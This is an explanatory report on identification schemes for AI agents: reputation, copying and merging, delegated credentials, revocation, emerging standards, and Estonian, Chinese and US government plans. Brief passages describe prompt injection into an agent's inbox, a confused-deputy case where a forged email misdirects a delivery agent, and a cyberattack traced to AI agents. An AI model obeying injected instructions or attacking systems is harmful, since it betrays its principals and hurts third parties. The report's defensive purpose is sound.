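In the proposed first version, the deployer, the company that runs the AI system for users, would link each ID to a description of the system, a database of incidents involving that system, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. So the ID would identify an instance, but most of the history would belong to the system. The furniture maker could find out whether agents of this type often fail to deliver, but not whether this seller does. The proposal would add a history for each instance if instances came to last longer.

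Several groups would probably want agents to have IDs. Governments want to investigate fraud, and could make banks ask for an ID before an agent moves a large sum. Online services want less abuse, and could restrict visitors without an ID. Large companies could avoid dealing with agents that lack one, and people's own AI assistants could check other agents' IDs on their behalf.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent creates sub-agents, perhaps through several AI companies, to make scam calls. The phone company logs each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The paper concedes that the police could probably trace the calls through internet providers anyway, so IDs might only save time. The scammer could also use agents without IDs, unless the phone company refused to connect them.

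The paper describes many other limits. A deployer can't detect every new instance, because users can combine several instances in their own software. Users can also avoid having a new instance linked to its ancestor by pasting the old conversation into a new session. People who run AI systems on their own computers have no deployer to give them an ID. Holders can lend their IDs or pass on what they bought, much as adults buy alcohol for minors. The information attached to an ID may be wrong. For example, by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. If attackers can forge IDs, innocent users may be blamed for someone else's spam.

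Even accurate IDs could do harm. Details of what an agent has done may reveal who its user is, and companies could track an ID from site to site, as they do with cookies, or use it to rank users. If agents with IDs came to deal mainly with one another, people who objected to IDs for these reasons might still need them for their agents.

### Thin and thick identification

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two purposes an ID might serve. Thin identification links every action of an AI system to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identification identifies the AI actor itself, as a unit that persists over time and pursues a coherent set of goals.

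Thin identification is often enough to recover the deposit. A court has to find someone who owes the furniture maker $2,000, and it doesn't matter whether the sales agent was one agent or eighteen. Thin identification fails if the principal is dead, bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. Arbel and colleagues think it also fails when a careful principal could not have foreseen what the agent would do. They imagine a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart when an employee went on a killing spree. The employee could choose not to kill anyone, but Wal-Mart can't watch all its employees all the time.

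To punish an agent, one has to know which agents to treat as one. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before a court can seize it. The law therefore has to treat the twins as two agents if they are indifferent to each other, but as one if they are allied.

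Arbel and colleagues are mainly concerned with legal liability, but reputation may need thick identification even more. Liability deals with a loss that has already happened, so it is enough to identify a responsible person who can pay. Buyers use reputation to predict how the next deal will go. The timber company's name helps them do that if its managers decide whether to ship, but it is much less useful if the company has a careful agent selling oak and a reckless one selling pine.

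For prediction, though, the unit needs only stable behaviour, which is much easier to observe than coherent goals. A vending machine that keeps people's coins deserves its bad reputation despite having no goals. Arbel and colleagues point out that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and that researchers can't yet read an AI system's goals from its weights. Goals do matter if the record is supposed to deter the agent as well as warn its customers.

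### A thousand copies

Suppose the seller's agent has completed 200 honest deals and the seller copies it a thousand times. How many sellers are there now? Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, show that the technical facts don't settle this. They simulated sixteen route-planning agents and sixteen exact copies, which carried out 64 tasks for eight customers under three sets of rules:

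- Each copy was a new supplier, which owned its skill and kept its pay.
- The original owner licensed the copied skill, and a temporary worker without an account did each job.
- Each copy was a successor, which shared some of the original's duties but didn't inherit its money.

The agents planned the same routes in the same time whether copies counted as suppliers, successors or licensed skill, but the economy had 40 participants under the first two rules and 24 under the third. The paper raises the question of when a copy should inherit a reputation but does not answer it. Every task in the simulation succeeded, so it provides no evidence on which rules work best when tasks fail.

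One possible rule is that each copy inherits the good record and is then judged on its own conduct. This would encourage cheating, because the seller could let one copy take deposits and disappear, then carry on with the next. Each new identity would cost almost nothing and start with a record of 200 good deals, so it wouldn't face the distrust that newcomers do. If that record is enough to get a $2,000 deposit, a thousand copies could collect $2 million before the first complaint.

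*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) deals with a similar problem in spending limits. If an agent may spend 100 units and two successors each inherit that limit, they can spend 200 in total while each stays within its own limit. In the paper's design, a fork (a split into several successors) divides the parent's remaining allowance among the successors. Buyers could treat trust similarly and set one ceiling on the total deposits that all the copies hold. However, the record is also evidence of competence, which copying doesn't dilute, because the thousandth copy negotiates as well as the first. So it makes sense for every copy to show the full record, while all of them share the limit on what buyers will risk.

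Another rule counts one copy's misconduct against every copy. This works well if a single principal runs them all. But suppose a software firm sells the same agent to a thousand shops, and one shopkeeper tells it to cheat. The other 999 would lose business over something they could not have prevented. The rule would also encourage sabotage, because a rival could buy a copy, make it misbehave and ruin the reputation of all the others.

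A fairer rule would have copies share a record if they have the same principal. Copies with different principals would share only complaints about faults in their common software, as in a product recall. Someone would then have to establish whether a fault lay in the software or in one principal's instructions.

### A copy that someone has altered

Chan and colleagues propose that when a user trains a system further, the result should get a new system identifier with a link to the original. The link does not settle how much of the original's record should carry over. If buyers ignore the link, a seller can get rid of a bad record by making a trivial change. If the whole record carries over, a principal gains nothing by finding and repairing a fault, and a reckless successor benefits from a careful version's good record. A seller may also change the model or the instructions without changing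 the ID or telling anyone.

An unequal rule would limit the abuse by having the altered agent keep all of its bad record for a while, but only part of its good one. Honest principals who made repairs would lose some business until the new version had built a good record, as newcomers do.

It is hard to say how much of an agent's good record should survive when the agent changes. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the crew replaces one by one. An agent may get new weights, then new instructions, then new memories, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent. A seller could exploit any threshold by making many small changes that each fall below it.

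*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* treats only the authorised successor as the continuation of the original agent, even if another copy has identical memories. This avoids the need to measure similarity. But if the principal chose the successor, the principal could claim after a fraud that the culprit was only a replica. To prevent this, the choice would have to be on file before the deal.

Restoring an older version raises the same issue. Zhu and Wang treat a restored version as a new generation, which doesn't regain authority the agent has already used up or lost. By the same logic, restoring Monday's version shouldn't erase Tuesday's fraud from the agent's record, though the restoration might count in the seller's favour if Tuesday's update caused the problem.

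### Merged agents

When two instances merge, Chan and colleagues would give the merged instance its own ID and link it to both parents, which may continue to run separately. Zhu and Wang leave merging out of their system. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes a design that lets owners combine components from several agents into a new agent with its own identity and keys.

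Averaging the parents' records would help cheats. If an agent that cheated in 5 of its 100 deals is merged with one that has 900 clean deals, the cheating rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, even if the new agent still contains the part that cheated. Using the worse record would prevent this, but it would punish anyone who had reused one harmless component of a bad agent, and after enough mergers nearly every agent would have a cheat among its ancestors. It is probably best to show both records separately, along with what the new agent took from each parent, and let buyers judge, though this would take some work even for software.

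### Agents that hire other agents

Suppose the seller's agent hires a sub-agent to collect deposits, and the sub-agent disappears with the money. If the complaint counts only against the sub-agent, the seller can hire a new one for every fraud. But if complaints count only against the seller, an honest seller loses business while the careless sub-agent it hired keeps a clean record.

Each complaint could instead go on the record of the party the complainant dealt with directly. The furniture maker would complain about the seller it paid, and the seller would complain about the courier it hired. An honest seller would still suffer for the courier's mistake, but it could refund the buyer and recover the money from the courier, as shops do with their suppliers. It would also have a good reason to check the courier's record before hiring it.

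Sub-agents that work under the seller's own authority need a stricter rule. In Arbel and colleagues' scheme, a sub-agent might have permission to spend up to $100, and whatever it does with that permission counts as an act of the legal entity, which can't shift the blame to the sub-agent. Some designs also limit what a principal gains from creating more agents. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running AI agents, a forked agent never gets wider permissions than its source, and retiring an agent also retires its children. When an ancestor's authority is withdrawn, Zhu and Wang's protocol cuts off all descendants that depend on it, including any that were offline at the time.

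### Agents that vanish and principals that dissolve

A sub-agent may exist for only a few milliseconds, long enough to compare two prices. There is no point in giving it its own reputation, because it will never make another deal. An ID can still help investigators work out which process sent which message, but the reputation has to belong to something that lasts. In Gurney and Morstatter's licensing version, 64 temporary workers came and went while the owners of the skill collected the pay, so complaints about the workers could count against the owners' reputation.

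Ramil and colleagues argue that central issuance is a poor fit for agents that people fork, clone and retire very quickly across platforms that don't trust one another, and they prefer identifiers derived from an agent's own keys. This is a good argument against registering every sub-agent centrally. But an issuer could register only the principal or the long-lived agent, and let them identify their own short-lived sub-agents. An agent can also easily generate new keys, so identifiers derived from keys don't prevent whitewashing unless they are linked to an owner. Ramil and colleagues' framework includes such a link.

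Suppose the timber company goes bankrupt. A complaint against it no longer hurts anyone, and its directors can found another company. The agent may continue under a new owner. If it keeps its good record, a fraudster can buy it and exploit the trust that others earned. But if a sale erases the record, the owner of a disgraced agent can clear its record by selling it to a friend. The record should therefore stay with the agent and show when the owner changed, so that buyers can give less weight to older praise, although an honest new owner would then have to win back some trust.

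A legal entity can outlast its first owner, and Arbel and colleagues would require owners to record every change of ownership publicly. But an owner could also dissolve the entity and form another. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding a new entity to discourage people from forming large numbers of them. To deter the oak seller, that cost would have to match the fee for a new ID, at least $2,200. A registry that listed each owner's earlier entities would make starting over much less useful.

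None of the five candidates handles every case well. The most workable choice is probably to give the ID to the lasting agent and link it to both the principal and the model, so that a complaint can go to whichever was at fault. The table shows what would happen to a bad record under each choice without these links.

| Case | Model | Instance | Lasting agent | Principal | Legal entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
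| A thousand copies | Hits every user of the model | Other copies stay clean | Depends on the inheritance rule | Covers all the copies it runs | Covers all copies acting for it |
| Altered copy | Lost if the model changes | New session starts clean | Depends on how much change breaks continuity | Remains | Remains |
| Merged agents | Splits if the parents used different models | Merged instance starts clean | Depends on how the records combine | Remains; unclear if the parents had different principals | Remains; unclear if the parents had different entities |
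| Hired sub-agents | Misses those on other models | Ends with the sub-agent | Stays with the hirer if buyers complain about the agent they paid | Reaches the hirer's principal | Covers whatever sub-agents do with its permission |
| Agent lasting milliseconds | Remains, but hits unrelated users | Worthless at once | Remains if the helper acted for a lasting agent | Remains | Remains |
| Dissolved principal | Remains, but hits unrelated users | Leads to nobody | Can follow the agent to a new owner | Lost; directors can start again | Remains unless the entity also dissolves |

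## How an ID is issued, checked and revoked

Suppose the timber company gives its sales agent a lasting ID. Before the furniture maker's purchasing agent pays the $2,000 deposit, it must check that it is negotiating with that sales agent, and that the timber company allows the sales agent to make deals like this one. Most proposals would make these checks with techniques that banks, browsers and company networks already use.

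### Registering the sales agent

The timber company first proves its identity to the issuer, much as it would to open a business bank account. The issuer checks that the company exists and that the applicant is authorised to act for it. This gives a cheated buyer someone to pursue, but it doesn't show that the company is honest or has any money. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent could also be linked to someone else who takes responsibility for its actions, such as an insurer. An insurer that refunds lost deposits may help the furniture maker more than knowing the seller's name.

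Next, the agent's software creates a secret key and a public key, and the registry records the public key alongside the agent's ID. The agent then signs a test message to show that it holds the matching secret key. This doesn't show that the agent is the only holder, because software can copy a key.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes preventing copying by tying each ID to a security chip with a built-in key that nobody can extract. Each chip could support only one ID, so a seller would need a thousand devices to get a thousand IDs. This would make large Sybil attacks expensive, but it would hardly affect a seller who needs one new ID for each fraud. The scheme accepts USB security keys, which cost far less than the roughly $2,200 needed to deter the oak seller from starting again. Agents without a chip could also register, at a lower level of trust.

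Finally, the issuer signs a credential that contains the agent's ID and public key, the company it acts for, what it may do and when the credential expires. In Arbel and colleagues' scheme, an agent might have permission to trade one class of assets, for up to $10,000, until a set date. The signature proves what the issuer stated when it signed, but not that the statement is still true, because the company may have retired the agent since.

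### Checking it before paying

The sales agent shows its credential to every buyer, and any of them could pass on a copy. So the purchasing agent asks the sender to sign a long random number, called a challenge, to check that it holds the secret key. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier exchange is useless. *AI Identity* points out that an ordinary access token, by contrast, works for anyone who captures it.

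A fraudster can still try to pass the challenge along. The fraudster poses as the sales agent to the furniture maker and as a buyer to the real sales agent, forwards the random number and returns the signed answer. To prevent this, the sales agent should sign the details of the deal together with the challenge, including who the buyer is and which bank account the deposit goes to.

The purchasing agent now checks three things:

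1. Signatures: the issuer really signed the credential, and the sales agent's answer fits the public key in it.
2. Scope: the credential allows this agent to sell $10,000 worth of oak and take a deposit.
3. Status: the issuer has not revoked the credential.

Arbel and colleagues estimate that each check against a registry would take 100 to 300 milliseconds. They cite US government data on broadband delays, not measurements of a working registry. That delay would be easily acceptable for a $10,000 purchase. An agent that checked a thousand sellers one after another would need up to five minutes, though it could run the checks in parallel or check only the seller it wants to buy from.

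If every check passes, that shows the purchasing agent that someone with the registered key agreed to the deal and that the company authorised deals of this kind. It doesn't show whether the oak exists or what state the sales agent is in. *AI Identity* describes current methods as authenticating the container of an identity, such as a certificate, and not the model, instructions or intentions behind it. An attacker could slip malicious instructions into the sales agent's inbox without changing its credential.

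One design described in *AI Identity* includes a hash of the model in the ID, so that the ID stops working if the company swaps the model. This would expose a silent replacement, but it wouldn't detect malicious instructions. The agent would also need a new ID after every model update, which would make it harder to build a lasting reputation.

Both sides should keep a log of the signed messages. If the oak never arrives, the furniture maker can then show what the sales agent promised and on whose authority. The log can't prove whether the oak was shipped. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) write in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing logs often capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated a task or what the user intended. An investigator might see that an agent made a payment but not why it treated the payment as authorised.

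### Passing authority to other agents

The sales agent may want a sub-agent to collect deposits. If the sales agent shares its secret key, nobody can tell from the signatures which of the two acted, and the company can't cut off one without cutting off the other. *AI Identity* reports that 45.6% of organisations nevertheless run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

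It is safer for the sales agent to sign a second, narrower credential for the sub-agent's own key. That credential might let the sub-agent collect deposits of up to $2,000 on oak orders until Friday. The purchasing agent checks that the issuer vouches for the sales agent, that the sales agent vouches for the sub-agent, and that the sub-agent has no permission the sales agent lacks. For example, an agent that may not sell pine can't authorise another agent to sell it. Arbel and colleagues point out that the purchasing agent can make these checks without deciding whether the sales agent and sub-agent count as the same agent.

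Within one company this is manageable, because the same system can grant permissions and enforce them. But suppose the sub-agent hires a haulage firm's agent, which books storage through a warehouse's agent. The warehouse may not recognise the issuer that vouched for the timber company. It may also interpret the permissions differently, for example if "arrange delivery" includes storage in the timber company's system but not in the warehouse's. *AI Identity* notes that without a shared vocabulary, software can't reliably tell whether permissions have widened as they pass from one agent to the next. And if the timber company withdraws a permission, the warehouse may keep acting on it until the change has passed through the other firms' systems.

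A person could approve each step, and a standard already exists for sending approval requests to a user's phone. However, agents can send requests much faster than people can answer them.

Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing methods suit a single organisation and few handovers of authority. OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password, works well for one handover. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that would let every service in a longer chain trace an agent's authority back to the original principal.

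Even a complete chain wouldn't prevent every misuse. If someone emails the haulage firm's agent a false change of address, the agent may deliver the oak to the wrong yard, with valid credentials at every step. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, because an outsider has tricked it into misusing its legitimate authority.

### Certifying how an agent works

The furniture maker may want to know more than who the seller is. Chan and colleagues propose certificates containing claims about an agent's behaviour, properties or operation. The claims might cover which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes sensitive information after use. The user, the company that runs the agent or an outside auditor could make these claims. A buyer would have to check that the claim is true and that the certificate belongs to the agent it is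 dealing with.

A certificate could also describe how capable an agent is. Chan and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may manipulate weaker ones more easily, so a user might want an agent to deal only with others that are no stronger than itself. A buyer with a weak purchasing agent would then avoid a seller with a state-of-the-art negotiating agent, even if both sides were honest.

Some claims are much easier to certify than others. An auditor can see which tools an agent has access to, but may not be able to tell how likely it is to ever break a safety rule. To find out whether an attacker has manipulated an agent, the auditor may need its logs, which can contain customers' private information. Certificates also go out of date, because an agent that has been running for months may no longer behave as it did during the audit.

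Certifiers can also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites. It claimed to verify their privacy policies but often didn't check them. In a 2009 study, Edelman found that websites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. This is adverse selection, in which the firms with the most to hide are the most eager to get a certificate. To avoid a repeat, Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and making them disclose how they work. Otherwise, a certificate might lead the furniture maker to trust the wrong sellers.

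### A design that keeps the principal's name private

All of this could reveal a lot about the people and firms behind agents. In August 2026, Gillian Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, hosted a workshop where 25 people from universities, AI labs, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies worked on agent infrastructure. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report the resulting design for agent IDs. They cite a recent cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as one reason for wanting IDs. Investigators eventually traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, but a future attacker might be harder to trace.

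The proposed ID system has three requirements. Checks should be stricter for more consequential actions, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. The system should collect little data and cause little friction, including for humans who have to prove that they aren't agents. It should also keep track of agents that split, copy themselves or merge, whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

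In the design, an agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a principal. The agent then receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which is different for each counterparty and doesn't reveal who the principal is, although the registry can trace it to the principal. Hadfield and colleagues compare it to a licence plate, which means little in itself but lets others trace the owner through a registry. As with personhood credentials, using a different identifier for each counterparty protects the seller's privacy but conflicts with the aim of a shared history.

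The agent also registers a profile. Its contents can vary by industry, but Hadfield and colleagues want some fields to become standard:

- an "agent bill of materials", which lists the underlying models, the tests that the model or agent has undergone, and the agent's provider
- the identity of the agent's principal
- authorisation: what the agent may do and who approved it
- further fields that depend on the context, such as a general description of what the agent is trying to achieve, or data that helps it work with other systems

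Counterparties can choose to ignore identity, confirm only that the agent has an identifier, or ask the registry for particular parts of the profile, if the agent permits it. The purchasing agent might ask for nothing when it requests a price list, and check that an identifier exists before it orders a free sample. That check shows only that the registry can trace someone, so before paying a $2,000 deposit, the purchasing agent would probably also want to see the seller's authorisation and perhaps the company's name.

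The design adds a data escrow, in which a neutral third party stores sensitive information and keeps it confidential. The escrow could cover the profile, the principal's details and the link between the principal and the identifiers. If an agent causes harm, the third party would release some or all of the data in response to due process of law. Arbel and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for payment cards, where a shop sees that a card is valid but the bank reveals the link to the cardholder only if legal process compels it to.

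If the oak never arrived, the furniture maker could take the identifier and the signed messages to court and ask for the seller's name. That might be slow and cost more than the $2,000 deposit, especially if the registry is abroad, so buyers who risk money would be safer asking for the name before they pay. The escrow is more useful where the stakes are higher, or where the victim never agreed to deal with the agent.

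The design's privacy would also depend on the profile. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller whose agent is looking for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Describing this aim in the agent's profile would reveal more than the traveller's name. An unusual combination of models and tools could also let several services recognise an agent even if its identifier changed each time. Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it, which is a good reason to request only the fields a deal requires.

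Hadfield and colleagues say that the design needs neither new laws nor a new government body, because industry could start with existing and proposed standards. Participation would then be voluntary, although a government could later require ID checks by law.

### Stolen and rented IDs

If thieves copy the sales agent's secret key, they can pass every check until someone revokes the credential. A security chip prevents copying, but a thief who controls the agent's computer may still be able to make the chip sign messages. A separate vault could instead store the agent's passwords and keys and use them on the agent's behalf. *AI Identity* notes that an attacker who breaks into the agent then finds no passwords or keys to steal. But an attacker who tricks the agent can still make it send the vault requests it shouldn't, so the vault should enforce its own limits on what it will do.

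Renting out a key is harder to stop. A company with an excellent record might let a fraudster use its sales agent's key for a fee. The signatures are genuine, the chip works as intended, and the owner doesn't want to report the misuse, so the issuer will probably hear about it only from victims.

The main deterrent to renting out an ID is what the owner stands to lose. With the oak seller's numbers, a patient company's reputation is worth about $18,000 in future profits. A fraudster who steals a single $2,000 deposit couldn't afford to pay that much for the ID, but one who collects ten deposits before the first complaint could. A ceiling on total deposits, like the one for copied agents, would make the fraud much less profitable. A company that is about to close might rent out its ID for very little. To deter it, the law would have to hold the owners responsible for whatever others did with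 the key. Arbel and colleagues' A-corps would only partly achieve this, because the owners would not usually lose more than they had invested.

### Taking an ID back

When a company reports a stolen key, the issuer has to let counterparties know. It can publish a list of revoked credentials, answer queries about individual credentials, or issue short-lived credentials and refuse to renew the compromised one. With any of these methods, a counterparty may still accept the stolen key after the company has reported it.

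A list is simple, and buyers can use their copy even when the issuer is offline. But if the purchasing agent downloads the list every morning at eight and the issuer revokes a credential at nine, the thief has 23 hours to collect deposits.

Checking with the registry before each deal closes most of this gap. But the registry then learns who is about to deal with whom, which pseudonyms are meant to hide from others. It also has to be available all the time. If it doesn't respond and the purchasing agent refuses to deal, one failure at the registry could halt a whole market. If the agent goes ahead anyway, a thief can keep using a revoked ID by blocking the query. The sensible choice depends on the stakes. For example, a buyer could accept a free sample without the check but wait for it before paying a large deposit.

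If credentials last an hour, a thief can use a stolen one for at most an hour after the issuer stops renewing it, and buyers don't have to ask anyone whether it has been revoked. But every honest agent needs a new credential every hour, and if the issuer is down for longer than that, none of them can prove who they are. An issuer could combine the methods, for example by issuing credentials that last a day and advising buyers to make a live check before large payments.

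### When the issuer fails

An attacker who takes over the issuer can create a new key, sign a credential that assigns the key to the timber company, and pass every check without stealing anyone's key.

Browsers come with a list of the organisations they trust to issue web certificates, called certificate authorities. Arbel and colleagues model their registry on this system because it already handles billions of checks a day. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued fraudulent certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers responded by rejecting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including those of honest customers, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Chan and colleagues warn that agent IDs that depend on certificate authorities would share their weaknesses.

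If buyers accept credentials from fifty issuers, an attacker only has to break into the weakest one. Accepting only one issuer reduces that risk, but leaves honest agents with no alternative if that issuer fails. Buyers could instead accept several issuers and limit which companies each may vouch for. Issuers could also publish every credential they sign in a public log, so that the timber company would notice one it had never requested. But a log that names principals would be hard to combine with pseudonymous identifiers.

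### Where the standards stand

A stranger's ID is useful only if both sides' software reads it the same way. Several bodies are working on standards, but none has finished one that covers the whole process. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) lets anyone submit an Internet-Draft, which is valid for six months and has no official standing. A working group may later adopt a draft and develop it into a standard. The proposals by Drake, by Reece, and by Kühlewind and Birkholz are all individual drafts, and the April version of Drake's expired in October.

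*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents could use existing standards instead of new ones. Its authors come from companies that include Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, but it is also an individual draft. In the version that *AI Identity* reviewed in April, the security section still read "TODO Security".

WIMSE, an IETF working group on identity for running software, is further along. It has adopted drafts on credentials and on the fresh signatures that prove possession of a key. According to the minutes of the July meeting, the hope was to finish the credentials draft by the November meeting. At that meeting, according to Flanagan, participants were still discussing whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or a particular instance of it. The IETF turned down Kühlewind's request for a session on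 auditing agents at the July meeting, but held one in November. The IETF's OAuth group has also taken up the problem of agents that work across several organisations, according to its charter text.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which it asked basic questions such as how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. The centre's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as "potential" and invites comments. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Shaping the future of AI security*, says the project concerns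 agents in enterprise settings. It isn't aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, such as the oak seller's agent from the furniture maker's perspective.

In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on a related problem, protecting access tokens from attackers. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines tell government agencies and their cloud providers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for agent identity, but it is a NIST blog post and not a formal standard.

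The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for signing in to websites, has a community group on identity for AI that published a white paper in October 2025 and sent comments to NIST in March 2026. In the comments, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the systems that manage identity and access as "still maturing", while people and agents already expect detailed and precise answers from them.

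Companies can give their own agents IDs without waiting for all this. *AI Identity* reports that Block, a payments company, already combines OAuth with standards for software identity in its working systems. But a furniture maker can check an unknown timber company's agent only if both companies happen to use compatible software and trust the same issuer.

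## Government plans for agent IDs

A government could get strangers to rely on the same issuer by issuing IDs itself or by telling everyone which system to use. Within two weeks in June 2026, Estonia announced ID codes for AI agents, China presented national standards that include an identity code, and a US senator published a draft bill with a federal registry.

### Estonia: a second identity for software

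On 17 June, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal to create "AI ID codes". According to the government's announcement, *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), the codes would let AI act for people, companies and organisations within clear limits that others can verify and audit. An owner could, for example, limit an agent to viewing data, drawing up a payment or spending up to a set amount. The announcement gave no launch date or technical design.

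Estonia's government wants to stop people from giving AI agents full use of their digital identities. Stan (2026), in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, explains that an agent cannot legally sign documents or log in as itself, so it uses its owner's credentials and can do whatever the owner can. Estonia's 1.3 million residents use their digital IDs to sign documents, see a doctor and marry, so an agent that uses one only to order timber has more power than it needs.

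*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), by a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gives a fuller account. It is a personal essay about public discussions, with a disclaimer that it does not reflect government policy, so the final design may differ.

Ilves starts from the personal code, an eleven-digit number that every Estonian resident has. Banks, pharmacies, schools and state registries all file their records under this number, so when two of their systems exchange data, the number identifies the person the data is about. The number isn't secret and appears on invoices and class lists. A thief who learns it can't log in or sign with it alone, because both require a separate card or phone and a PIN.

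Estonians already use these numbers to act for one another. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in as herself, and the tax board's system checks what the company allows her to do. Ilves found more than 191 permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. A company can also let one employee view its bank account, another prepare payments and only a board member approve large ones. Each mandate states who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. The tax board can therefore tell the accountant from the owner, but it could not tell an AI agent from the owner if the agent filed the return with the owner's login.

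Under the design being discussed, a person would request a "linked machine identity" for software, a second number in the same format as their personal code. The working assumption is that these numbers would begin with 9, so that anyone could tell them apart from a person's. A separate register would record each number and its owner. Ilves thinks companies might be able to request them too.

The owner would keep one machine identity, and whatever software they were using at the time would act through it, so the number would not belong to any particular agent. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, another former government technology chief, who points out that one person may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a single day. If companies were eligible, the timber company could change its sales agent's model every month and still use the same number, with a mandate to sell up to $10,000 worth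 of oak until the end of the year.

Attaching the number to the principal avoids most of the difficulties with copied, altered and merged agents, because nobody has to decide where one agent ends and another begins. But like any such record, it provides little information about any single agent, although the agents' mandates could differ.

Estonia's official announcement describes limited powers that an owner gives to an agent, and Michal wanted it to be clear who is ultimately responsible. Such a mandate is like a company payment card, which lets the holder spend up to a limit while the company gets the bill. The announcement doesn't support Bloomberg's headline, "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers", or a former Estonian minister's musing about the first official non-human member of society. Ilves writes that Estonia is "not (now)" aiming to give agents new rights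 or legal personhood, which leaves the question open.

### China: one code for each agent

China's plan is further along. On 26 June, officials presented seven national documents on "agent interconnection", which cover how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find one another, work together and use tools. State television reported that the aim is a unified identity framework for all AI agents, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026).

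The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how an agent gets its code:

1. A registration service provider verifies the agent.
2. The provider opens an account for it, allocates an identity code and issues credentials.
3. Before two agents work together, each authenticates the other.
4. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.

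The ministry describes the allocation as central but doesn't name the providers, so it is unclear whether public bodies or private companies will allocate the codes. The code is an identifier with several levels, like a phone number with a country code and an area code. A separate description lists what the agent can do, which helps others find a suitable agent. An agent buying oak could search these descriptions for a timber seller, then check the seller's identity before negotiating.

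Each code belongs to exactly one agent, but one company could still collect many codes. The ministry also doesn't explain when a copied or altered agent counts as a new one, so it is unclear how well the codes would prevent whitewashing.

The standards are voluntary for now. The "Z" in their number, GB/Z 185-2026, marks them as guiding technical documents. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) that the national standards body plans to make the identity code documents mandatory once pilot users have tested them. SESEC expects that all agents operating in China, including those of foreign companies, may then need a code. Chinese officials say they deliberately publish guidance first in fast-moving fields, to build agreement quickly, and turn it into firmer rules later.

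The first agents already have codes, according to 每经网's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a state television report on a Chinese news site. It describes a July ceremony in Beijing to mark the first batch of more than 2,000 codes for agents in key industries. 马 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, reports that more than two dozen organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, joined the first pilot of the wider system in December 2025. In May, three government departments called on companies to put the standards into practice.

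China has adopted its plan as guidance and begun to run it on a small scale. The ceremony shows that the providers can issue codes, but not how often agents check them or whether any agent has refused to deal with another for lack of one. With only 2,000 codes in circulation, a purchasing agent that required one would have to turn away almost every seller in the country.

### United States: a registry of providers

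Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. It then went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (US Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill has not become law, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the committee to change it.

The bill is mainly about competition. It would give people the right to have an AI agent of their choice handle their shopping, posts and account settings on any platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The platforms would have to admit outside agents on fair terms and could not favour their own. The hope, as Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) describes it, is that independent agents could help people find the best deals and avoid manipulative web design. But platforms that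 have to admit agents also need a way to keep out dangerous ones, which the registry would partly provide.

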